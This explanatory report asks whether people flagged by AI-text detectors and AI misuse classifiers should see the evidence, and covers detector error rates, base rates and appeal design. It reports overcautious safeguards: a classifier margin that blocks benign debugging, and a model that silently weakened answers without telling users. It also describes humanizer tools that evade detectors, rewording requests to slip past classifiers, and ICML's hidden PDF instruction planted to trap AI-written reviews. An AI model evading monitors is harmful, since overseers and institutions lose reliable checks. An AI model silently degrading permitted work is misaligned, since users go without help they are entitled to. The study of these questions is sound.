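# Should people flagged by automated AI-use monitors see the evidence against them?

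## How a person gets flagged, and what could be disclosed

Universities run essays through software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote them, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies run classifiers over what their customers type and what the models reply. A person flagged by such a system can lose a grade, a job offer or an account. Some organisations then show the person the score and the highlighted sentences, others send a one-line notice, and some have told people nothing. People in education, hiring, fraud control and the AI industry disagree about whether organisations should show the evidence, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what that evidence consists of.

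### Two kinds of monitor

An AI-use monitor is an automated system that judges a person's use of AI. Many monitors estimate whether the person used AI at all. The best known are AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate whether an AI model wrote a text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) lists several, including GPTZero, Originality.AI, Grammarly's checker and Turnitin's. Other monitors look for AI use without analysing the wording. Hao, who works at the testing organisation ETS, describes systems that log keystrokes, because people pause, backtrack and revise when composing an essay but mostly don't when copying out a finished one. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines the pattern of scores in a class, and concludes that odd patterns are a reason to suspect unauthorized AI use but can't prove it. Software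 that watches a candidate's screen or face during a remote exam or job interview is also used to detect AI use.

AI companies run misuse classifiers on users' requests and the model's replies to find breaches of their rules. The company already knows that the person used AI, so the classifiers check what the person used it for. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes its classifiers as versions of its Claude models, each prompted or fine-tuned to spot one type of violation, and says that several can run at once during a conversation. Employers do much the same when they log and automatically screen what staff type into a chatbot.

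The difference affects what evidence could be disclosed. Usually only the student saw the essay being written, so a detector's evidence is an inference from the finished text. An AI company holds the whole conversation, and disputes are about what it means: a hired security tester and a criminal may type the same request. Some products do both jobs. In Clarity, a writing space that Turnitin sells to universities, an instructor can replay how a document developed and, if the built-in AI assistant is on, read the student's chats with it.

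### From an essay to a sanction

When a student submits an essay at a university that has switched on Turnitin's detector, the essay is the item, meaning the thing that the monitor evaluates. Turnitin first removes anything its model does not recognise as prose sentences, such as headings, references and tables. If fewer than 300 words of an English essay remain, Turnitin does not process it. Otherwise, the model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. A score is the number that a classifier gives to an item, and it need not be the probability that anyone broke a rule.

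The operator flags an item if its score reaches a set threshold. Turnitin labels a sentence "AI" if its score is over a threshold that the company doesn't state in its FAQ. The percentage at the top of the report is the share of sentences over that threshold. If 21 of 50 sentences are over it, the report shows 42%, which doesn't mean there is a 42% chance that the student cheated. If the share is between 1% and 19%, the report shows an asterisk instead of a number, because Turnitin found more false positives (honest work that the detector marks as AI) in that range.

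Other detectors reach their verdicts differently, so the same figure can mean different things. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-supplied ideas in long texts, presents detectors that estimate how likely it is that a human wrote a document and flag it if the estimate falls below a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of a calibration set of 80,000 human documents. The threshold was 0.137 for one version of the detector and 0.087 for another, so only the first would flag a document that scored 0.10 on both. For Pangram 4, a commercial detector, the same paper adds the fraction of the text that the tool judges AI-written to half the fraction that it judges AI-assisted, and calls the text AI if the sum is at least one half. An essay judged 20% AI-written and 60% AI-assisted scores exactly one half, so the paper would call it AI. *Who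 Wrote This?* (2026) points out that an instructor who sees only "98% AI-generated" cannot tell whether the figure is the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, a fraction of the text, or a model score rescaled to look like a probability.

This process produces a flag, the monitor's signal that an item or person is suspect, before anyone decides what to do. Turnitin leaves the finding of misconduct to educators, and its instructor guide, *Using the AI Writing Report*, warns against acting on the report alone. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* asks subject experts to review every result and use it as supporting evidence. If the reviewer still suspects the student, the university follows its own misconduct procedure, including any sanction and appeal it provides for.

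A student may go through much of this process without seeing the report, because instructors and administrators see it by default, while students see it only if an instructor releases it or sends them a copy. Since January 2026, Turnitin has also let authorship investigators view a student's AI score for each submission once they accept a disclaimer.

### From a coding session to a suspended account

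A developer with a personal Claude subscription might ask Claude Fable 5.2 to repair the login page of a web application whose project folder contains an old exploit script from a security test. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request along with everything the model reads, including files, web results and memory, so text that the developer never typed, such as this script, can trigger a block. Facts about the account can also matter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to reduce false positives on another of its models.

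The company keeps a score that the user doesn't see. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for flagged conversations on consumer accounts and seven years for the classification scores. The company could therefore hold a score for years after deleting the text it was based on, and nobody could then show the user that text.

In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual use" (work that serves both attackers and defenders) and benign uses. It also applies a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and Anthropic accepts that it will catch some benign work, such as debugging. A flag from this classifier may therefore mean only that a request did not look safe enough, not that the user is probably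 an attacker.

After a flag, the conversation switches immediately, without human review, to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the developer sees a notice of the switch. The developer can edit the message and try again, switch back to Fable, or send feedback. Any human involvement comes later. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn a user or close the account, and a banned user can appeal through a form described in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, but these totals cover bans for any reason, including signing up from an unsupported country.

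OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a different sequence for businesses that build on its models. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, once suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds", requests return an error code and access may stop temporarily. The customer can contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends. If the customer has given each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access because of one person's actions. OpenAI also tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation, but recipients can easily miss this distinction between a flag and a decision.

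### Levels of disclosure

An organisation can choose among several levels of disclosure, from telling the flagged person nothing to giving them full access to the evidence. The table lists these levels for the student and the developer.

| Level | The student learns | The developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A lower mark, with no reason | Weaker answers, with no sign of why |
| Notice that something was done | That a panel is looking at the essay | That the session moved to another model |
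| The rule concerned | The course's ban on AI-written prose | The policy on offensive cyber work |
| The specific item | The highlighted sentences | The message or file that triggered the classifier |
| Score and threshold | 42%, and the lines it crossed | The classifier's number and its cut-off |
| Error rates and tests | How often the detector flags honest essays, and how the vendor measured it | The same for honest requests |
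| Access to the monitor | A chance to run other texts through it | A chance to run other requests through it |

Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of disclosing nothing, since it launched with some safeguards that weakened its answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers including Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, criticized the limits. Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11, 2026. Tech Jack Solutions reported that flagged requests now visibly switch to another model and that software calling the model receives a machine-readable reason.

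A notice that names the rule tells a flagged person more than one that only reports the flag. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reproduces the message that stopped a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in April 2026. The message linked to the usage policy, named the area ("violative cyber content") and gave a form for requesting an exemption. It did not identify the part of the request that triggered the flag or give a score. Helton applied and was approved for dual-use work a few days later. In that case, the user regained access without seeing a score, but through approval of the user rather than a re-examination of the flag.

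An organisation does not have to disclose these levels in order. Turnitin publishes an error rate but by default does not show students their individual scores. It aims to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of fully human documents, and tests each update on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT. Rules and error rates describe the monitor, so an operator can publish them before it has flagged anybody. The triggering item and the score concern one person, so someone has to decide case by case whether to disclose them. An operator can also disclose part of a level. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, and says it does so in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, which indicates how its classifiers compare but does not give their error rates.

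The design of a monitor also limits what evidence its operator can show. Hao explains that some detectors use features a person can inspect, such as perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Others learn directly from raw text. These tend to be slightly more accurate, but their operators struggle to explain why an essay scored high. GPTCollider, a tool Hao built with a colleague, gives students evidence they can dispute. It compares an exam essay with a pool of perhaps 200 AI essays written to the same question and shows the passages that overlap. This works only if the exam has a few fixed questions.

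### Who sees it, and when

Arguments about disclosure often conflate three choices: what to show, whom to show it to, and when. By default, Turnitin shows its report to staff rather than students. OpenAI sends its error code to the business that holds the account, which may not pass it on to the user who triggered it. A university could show a report to a student's adviser or union representative, and a company could show a score only to a court. Some evidence goes to the authorities, so the police could receive a conversation that the user does not know was flagged. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which major US AI companies refer users' conversations to the state. Its evaluators checked, among other things, whether each company explains how it detects and reviews conversations, and gave no credit for a clause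 that merely lets the company "determine" a violation.

Evidence is more useful to a flagged person before a decision than after it. A student who sees the highlighted sentences before a hearing can bring relevant drafts and notes, while one who sees them afterwards can use them only in an appeal. The developer gets an explanation only after the session has switched models, which matters little if a retry takes a minute. Late disclosure matters more when an account is closed. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and export their data, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation, so some people may have to contest a ban without the conversations that led to it.

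### The arguments in outline

Supporters of disclosure say that people cannot answer evidence they have not seen, and that the accused often have records that would expose a mistake, such as earlier drafts or a contract for a security test. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) treats detector output as weak evidence and recommends pairing every flag with drafting history. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites work suggesting that even accurate detectors would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a single large conference.

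Opponents say that each disclosed detail also helps the people the monitor is meant to catch, since anyone who knows the score and the threshold can reword a text or request until it is no longer flagged. They add that the accused can misread a bare number as easily as the accuser can, and that showing evidence and hearing replies takes staff time that an operator with millions of users may not have.

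## What a score shows about one person

If an AI-text detector gives a paper submitted to a conference a score of 0.87, that does not mean there is an 87% chance that the author broke the rules. An unadjusted score only ranks texts by how closely they resemble the AI-written examples the detector was trained on. A vendor can adjust its scores so that 87% of the test texts scoring 0.87 were AI-written, but that figure holds only where human and AI texts occur in the same proportions as in the vendor's test. Test collections are often half AI-written, while perhaps one conference author in a hundred has broken the rule.

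The operator's settings can also change the score. In 2026 the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its submissions with Pangram. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it estimates has a probability above 0.75 of containing AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, much as Turnitin's is a percentage of sentences. With these default windows, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more. When the organisers reran the same papers with windows of about 100 words, only 12.7% did.

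### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule connects a flag to the chance that the person broke the rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If 5% of authors broke the rule, the odds that a randomly chosen author did are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. These are the prior odds. A flag multiplies them by the true positive rate (the share of rule-breakers whom the monitor flags) divided by the false positive rate (the share of rule-keepers whom it flags):

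posterior odds = prior odds × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, work through an example from academic publishing. A conference uses a detector with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.01, which is strong by current standards. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that an author is guilty by 80. With a base rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 80:19, or slightly better than 4 to 1. With a base rate of 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 80:99, so a flagged author is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

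| Base rate | False positive rate | Violators flagged | Compliant authors flagged | Chance that a flagged author broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 160 | 990 | 14% |

To be 95% sure that a flagged author is guilty when 1% of authors break the rules, the conference would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,350, if it still caught 80% of violators. A flag is weaker evidence where violations are rarer, as they may be among an AI company's customers. If one in 10,000 of ten million users misused a model, a classifier that caught 80% of offenders and wrongly flagged 1% of other users would flag 800 of the 1,000 offenders and almost 100,000 other people.

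The formula gives every flag the same weight, but some flags are stronger evidence than others. For a paper that scored exactly 0.87, the right multiplier is how often violators get that score divided by how often compliant authors do. An author who learns only that the software flagged the paper can't tell whether it barely crossed the threshold or scored higher than any compliant author's paper in the vendor's tests.

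Other evidence changes the odds in the same way. Suppose a full editing history is ten times as common among honest authors as among violators. Producing one would cut the 81% in the first row of the table to about 30%, provided the history and the score are independent evidence. The NeurIPS organisers also counted other evidence against authors. They rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90%, and another 22 that scored lower, but at least 50%, and whose authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration. But declaring no AI use, or declaring nothing, should raise the odds of a violation only if it is more common among violators, and an author who used no AI would also declare none.

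### How often current detectors are wrong

Studies published in 2026 report that the same commercial detectors flag between 0% and 80% of texts that could be considered honest work. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as honest.

The lowest false positive rates come from text written before ChatGPT. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. They assumed that nobody used a chatbot in the first three years, so any flag from then is a false positive. On average, GPTZero labelled at least one essay "AI" with high confidence for 0.8% of these early applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Counting essays labelled "mixed" as well raised Pangram's rate to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.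 An institution that treats "mixed" as a violation therefore accepts this higher false positive rate.

A vendor's error rate per document also understates the risk to a person who submits many documents. GPTZero's false-flag rate was only 0.1% to 0.3% per essay, but each applicant wrote several essays, and any of them could be falsely flagged. A student who hands in dozens of essays during a degree is more likely still to be falsely flagged at least once.

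*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a University of Notre Dame study, appears to contradict these results. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They ran the abstracts through Pangram and GPTZero with a threshold of 0.50. Neither tool flagged any of the older abstracts. Of the recent ones, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers also had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, refine every abstract, and the tools flagged between 38% and 80% of the refined versions, depending on the tool and the period.

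The two studies agree about text that people certainly wrote without a chatbot. Notre Dame's higher figures are for other kinds of text. Some of the recent abstracts were probably written with AI help, and the researchers could not know which, so they do not call the 9% to 15% a false positive rate. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology ones, which could mean that theologians use AI more or that their style scores higher. The figures for refined abstracts depend on the prompt. The study treats the refining as light editing, but the prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract so that it read better and sounded more human, not just correct its grammar. Whether a flag on such a text is an error depends on what the author's institution allows.

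Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested AI help closer to what many rules permit. They had AI models polish 3,499 peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier, with instructions to preserve the content, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. In the harder of their two tests, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. For unpolished reviews the rates were 0% and 1%.

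A reviewer's risk also depended on which chatbot they used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of reviews polished with GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished with Qwen-3-30B. With looser prompts, such as ones that included the paper under review, the models sometimes added points of their own, and Pangram labelled about 20% of these reviews "AI". Saha and colleagues assumed a 3% false positive rate to get their figure of 2,250 wrongful accusations among the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025. That figure would be right only if every reviewer had polished a review with AI and none had broken the rule.

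These rates make a flag much stronger evidence in some places than in others. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56% of the applicants in the admissions study, and the program had banned generative AI. Even if it flagged honest applicants at the highest rate from the early years, 1.4%, only about one flagged applicant in forty would be innocent. This assumes that honest people still write as they did in 2020, which may not be true now that people read so much AI prose.

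Less careful products do much worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, who ran four detectors on 1,992 everyday texts. Open systems wrongly flagged up to 78% of the human texts as AI-written, and only one commercial tool still worked when the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 unedited AI texts, but with a sample of 200 human texts, the underlying false positive rate could still be about 1.5%.

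Detectors may also react to things that have nothing to do with writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that in some popular test collections the human texts kept line breaks from PDF files while the AI texts came as one block. Re-wrapping the lines of an AI-written abstract, without changing a word, reversed 20% to 27% of one public detector's correct decisions. When Isley and colleagues stripped leftover formatting, headers and essay questions from their files, 865 essays went from "AI" to some other label. A flagged person therefore has a reason to ask for the exact text the software received, as well as the score.

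### Newer models and rewritten text

The share of AI-written text that a detector catches can change whenever an AI company releases a model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human originals. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

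Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. A set of 23, one for each model version, caught nearly all the AI rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Even an institution that keeps up with new models may therefore have to choose which error to accept. In September 2026, shortly after they finished, Pangram retired the version of its detector they had tested, so the error rates they published for it describe an old product.

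A flag can be strong evidence even if the detector misses most AI text. Pangram caught only about 20% of Muse-Glimmer text, but its false positive rate was 0.02%, so a flag multiplies the odds that an author used AI by about 1,000. If 1% of authors use AI, about 91% of those flagged would have used it. However, the false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on one error in 5,000. At 0.11%, the top of the researchers' confidence interval, the 91% would fall to 65%.

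A clean score is much weaker evidence of honesty. Accused people sometimes run their text through a second detector and offer the result in their defence. In the Notre Dame study, GPTZero missed about half of the recent abstracts that Gemini had refined, so a clean GPTZero result would at best halve the odds that Gemini had refined a text. If the two detectors tend to miss the same texts, it would lower the odds by less.

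People can also use "humanizers", which reword AI text so that detectors miss it. The Notre Dame researchers ran their AI-written abstracts through one called Undetectable AI, after which Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4%. Saha and colleagues used the same company's tool on fully AI-generated reviews, and GPTZero still labelled 86.7% of them "AI", while Pangram labelled 44.6% "AI" and 48.2% "mixed". The studies differed in the texts, the detector versions and perhaps the humanizer's settings, and neither shows which difference mattered. In Saha's study, humanizing also raised the share of reviews GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3% to 65.6% among reviewers who had only polished their own work. Someone who tries to hide permitted editing may therefore look guiltier.

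### Writers whose honest work scores high

The false positive rate that matters to an accused person is the rate for people who write like them. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that several detectors flagged essays by non-native English speakers far more often than essays by native speakers. The usual explanation is that many detectors of the time flagged text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable.

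Later tests have had mixed results. Hao points out that the 2023 dataset was small and that a later test found carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, which its detector no longer processes. Isley and colleagues found no difference in false positives for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which, across sixteen systems, writing by learners of English was labeled machine-generated more often. The original explanation also doesn't hold in Czech, where *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

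Bias against non-native writers seems to be real in some detectors and small or absent in the best commercial ones, so an accuser has to show which kind produced the flag. *Style as a Confound* (2026) adds that a non-native writer's high score might reflect the subject, the conventions of a discipline or personal habit instead of language ability. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) could cite only anecdotes about autistic writers when it appeared. If a detector's false positive rate is five times higher for a group, a flag on someone in that group is only a fifth as strong, even if the published average is accurate.

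### What would make a score answerable

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that the accused cannot rebut a score of "0.87" because it is not a claim. They say a more accurate detector that returned the same number would leave the conference with the same problem. They want detectors to report on a stated hypothesis instead. The null hypothesis is that the text was produced in a permitted way, and the alternative is that it was produced in a prohibited way. The report should also name the population used to set the threshold and give the test's false positive rate for that population.

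The choice of hypothesis matters because detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, while most rules now ban only some uses of AI. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two reviewers. One writes a review and asks a chatbot to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which breaks the rules, and then writes every word of the review alone. An AI-text detector would give the first reviewer the higher score.

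One proposal is to replace "AI detected" with wording such as "estimated probability of prohibited drafting is 0.38" and a note that calibration is weak for reviews under 300 words. A reviewer could then respond that the review is only 280 words long, that the assumed base rate is too high, or that handwritten notes show who did the thinking.

Their other sample report gives a p-value of 0.049 from a test calibrated on the conference's long reviews from 2025. This is easier to misread. It means 4.9% of permitted reviews would look at least as suspicious, and flagging reviews at that level is roughly what led to 990 compliant authors being accused in their example. A report should therefore give the base rate with a p-value, just as it should with a score.

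Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also distinguish levels of access to evidence, from the finished text alone, to text plus a declaration of AI use, to records from approved tools, to an almost complete view of the work. The more an institution can see, the less it has to infer. They accept that such records are costly and intrusive, and warn against logging reviewers' keystrokes to catch cheats. Their framework is a proposal, and they leave it to future tests to determine whether workflow evidence separates permitted from prohibited use much better than text does.

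ICML, another large AI conference, has already used evidence that comes close to this standard. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. The phrases tested the specific hypothesis that the reviewer had given the PDF to an AI model. The rule prohibited exactly that, because the organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI at all. A person checked every flag, since an honest reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reviewers, according to a corrected count of the reviewers.

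The one-in-ten-billion figure slightly overstates the case, because an honest review will contain some phrases from the list by accident. If it contained 50, the chance that both phrases the organisers drew were among them would be about one in 12 million, which is still negligible across roughly 80,000 reviews. A reviewer who saw the instruction and the two phrases could check the match without knowing any statistics. However, the trap catches only careless people, because anyone who knows about it can remove the hidden text.

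### Detectors that explain their output

A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. AI-text detectors have no such source to show, so researchers have tried to make them produce explanations for their results.

Many systems add reasons after the detector produces its score. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each word or feature pushed the score up or down. Another tool, Anchor, produces rules, for example that a text containing "delve" will get the verdict "machine" 70% of the time. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) calls explanations "faithful" if they accurately describe what the detector does, and warns that unfaithful ones create a false sense of understanding.

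*NotAI.AI* (2026) presents a detector that passes its SHAP results to a language model, which turns them into sentences. Two other AI models checked 500 of these explanations for whether they correctly stated if each feature pointed towards AI or human writing. One judged 98.8% of them correct and the other 95.4%. This tests how accurately the sentences report the SHAP results, so it does not show that the detector's verdicts were right.

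A faithful explanation of a wrong flag would help the accused by exposing the mistake. If a detector had reacted to line breaks, a faithful explanation would show that, and a student could quickly get the flag dismissed. An explanation that merely sounded sensible might cite generic phrasing instead and make the accusation look stronger. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely used explanations to find out whether detectors recognise authorship or only the style of a particular collection of texts.

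Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, built TELL, a detector that marks passages and writes its reasons as part of reaching a verdict. Readers can check some of these reasons. In one AI-written text about file sharing, for example, TELL pointed to a sentence that described two servers, one of which was both server and client. On 5,000 test texts, half of them AI-written, TELL caught 63.8% of the AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. MAGE, an older detector, ranked texts almost as well overall but caught only 4.2% at that rate, so a detector with a good overall ranking can still miss most AI texts when false positives are kept low. About 98% of TELL's flags would be right in this test set, but only about 39% would be right if 1% of texts were AI-written, however good the reasons look.

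Creo and Ranganath could not afford human judges, so they had five AI judges compare TELL's reasons with comments by human experts on 200 documents. The judges preferred TELL's reasons 72.3% of the time. They looked for qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, and TELL's training also rewarded reasons that an AI judge found credible. Neither the comparison nor the training shows that the stated reasons produced the verdict. One could test this by rewriting the marked passages and seeing whether the verdict changes.

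Creo and Ranganath also warn that a detector's reasons can anchor people to its answer even when it is wrong, which is a danger for a misconduct panel as much as for a teacher. In many of the failed cases they inspected, they found nothing specific that marked the text as human or AI. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would have the detector return "insufficient evidence" for such texts.

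## How a flagged person gets a wrong decision corrected

Explaining a score helps a wrongly flagged person only if someone with the power to change the decision acts on the explanation. Contestability, the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed, depends on several steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the error uncorrected.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 submissions on Australia's draft AI ethics framework from companies, universities, community groups and individuals. Most of the steps below come from those submissions.

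| Step | What the person needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | A notice of the decision and of how to challenge it | The deadline passes, or a student puts a low mark down to a weak essay |
| Understanding the ground | The rule, the item and the claim about it | The person answers the wrong accusation |
| Finding counter-evidence | The text or request that the monitor processed, and time to collect records | Drafts and logs disappear, or don't bear on the claim |
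| Reaching a reviewer | A clear route to someone with authority to overturn the decision | The same person or software repeats the verdict |
| Getting a remedy | A new decision, and repair of what followed from the old one | The mark changes, but the scholarship has gone |
| Correcting the monitor | An operator that records overturned flags and their causes | The monitor flags the next person for the same wrong reason |

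People often fail to get an appeal started. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that American states using automated decisions had failed to notify people, explained decisions poorly or told them too little about how to appeal. Social media users have had similar trouble with private companies. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that 230 of the 519 users Sarah Myers West surveyed about content moderation had appealed and 245 had not, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply.

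### What counts as a wrong decision

A flagged person who knows the basis for a decision can challenge it in more than one way. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls a decision normatively contestable if it gets the facts wrong, as when a university punishes a student who did not cheat, and epistemically contestable if the available evidence doesn't justify it.

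A flagged author needs different evidence for each of the two grounds. In the earlier example of a conference where 1% of authors break the rule, a flagged author has a 45% chance of being guilty. A panel that punishes only people who are probably guilty should not act on that flag alone. To argue this, the author needs the detector's error rates and an estimate of the base rate, but does not have to prove anything about how they wrote the paper. If 5% of authors break the rule, the chance rises to 81% and the evidence supports the panel's decision. An innocent author then has to bring new facts, such as drafts, because more detail about the score will not overturn the decision.

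*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* also describes a weaker ground for contesting a decision, "somewhere contestability", where the system misjudges some nearby case. If a detector flags an abstract but clears it when only the line breaks change, at least one verdict is wrong, and the author has a reason to doubt the flag. To find such a case, the author needs to be able to run texts through the detector. The paper ties all these grounds to the decision makers' own principles, because most disputes end in negotiation between the person and the organisation rather than in court.

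Some explanations do little to help a person contest a decision. Ustun and colleagues, whose work Lyons and colleagues discuss, built a toolkit that lists the changes a person could make to get a different result from a model. A bank can usefully tell an applicant that it would have approved a smaller loan. The same kind of list would show a flagged student which sentences to reword, which would not help overturn a finding already made and could help cheats avoid detection. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting looks back at a past decision. A list of changes helps a challenge mainly when it shows that something irrelevant, such as stray line breaks, caused the result.

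The same paper observes that information about a model's uncertainty is not really an explanation but can still help someone argue for overturning a decision. It adds that when a human decides with a model's advice, the affected person also has to understand how the human used that advice. A flagged student, for example, needs to know both the score and whether the panel treated it as decisive.

A flagged person usually has to rely on their own records as counter-evidence, and these don't always persuade. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a social media design that lets creators attach source images and prompt histories to a picture and shows them to viewers beside an AI-image detector's result. The 15 creators said the records helped them explain their work. The 15 viewers also used the records, but when they approved of a creator's disclosure, they did not consistently trust what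 the picture showed. One of two creators interviewed at the design stage regarded prompts as proprietary, and a writer asked for a full editing history may feel the same.

### Building the challenge into the system

An appeal happens after the harm, and much of the theory of contestability concerns what an organisation should do earlier. Marco Almada, a legal scholar, proposed "contestability by design" in 2019. As Lyons and colleagues summarise it, Almada wanted a representative sample of the people affected to help design a system, so that they would spot risks before anyone had to appeal. Almada also wanted the system to give people information about a decision and a way to contest it. A university following this advice would have students, including some writing in a second language, test a detector and its report before any instructor used it.

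In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues call for tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system and a way for individuals to request human review. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), observe that American proposals concentrate on governing systems in advance, and argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, wants explanations to cover why an organisation built and deployed a system as well as how the system reached a particular result. A flagged student would then learn why the university chose this detector and what it expected the detector to catch.

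The closest precedent for monitoring people's work is a tool by Hirsch and colleagues that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. They feared that managers could use its output as "a blunt assessment tool". Their remedies were to test the model, show therapists its confidence, let them trace each rating to its source, train them to use the tool, and keep checking it for systematic faults.

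That continued checking matters because individual appeals can succeed without changing the monitor. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its "real name" policy. Facebook's automated systems repeatedly suspended Native American users with surnames like his. Facebook let Brown Eyes restore his name, and many others appealed, but it changed the system only after the community went to the press.

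An operator that records why it overturned each flag can find such faults sooner. If ten cleared students had all submitted PDFs with hard line breaks, the university could check whether the line breaks triggered the flags, a pattern none of the students could have found alone. Overturned flags still undercount the errors, because they leave out innocent people who never appeal. Several of the Australian submissions therefore asked for audits and independent oversight alongside appeals, and pointed out that one person would struggle to notice a bias against a group.

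### Feeling fairly treated and getting an error corrected

*User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who moderate online platforms, puts correcting wrong decisions first among the purposes of appeals. It also mentions giving users a voice. Experiments have mostly measured something like this second purpose, by asking people how fair a process seemed.

The results are mixed even on that measure. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on unfavourable Facebook moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs tested improved participants' ratings of the decisions' fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, or of their own feeling of control. Participants who wrote appeals disputed the decision and also objected to the use of automation and the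 inconsistency of the whole system. However, the cases were hypothetical, and no appeal could change the outcome. *AppealMod* (2023) concludes that researchers should still test appeal designs in real settings, partly because winning or losing affects how satisfied people are with a process.

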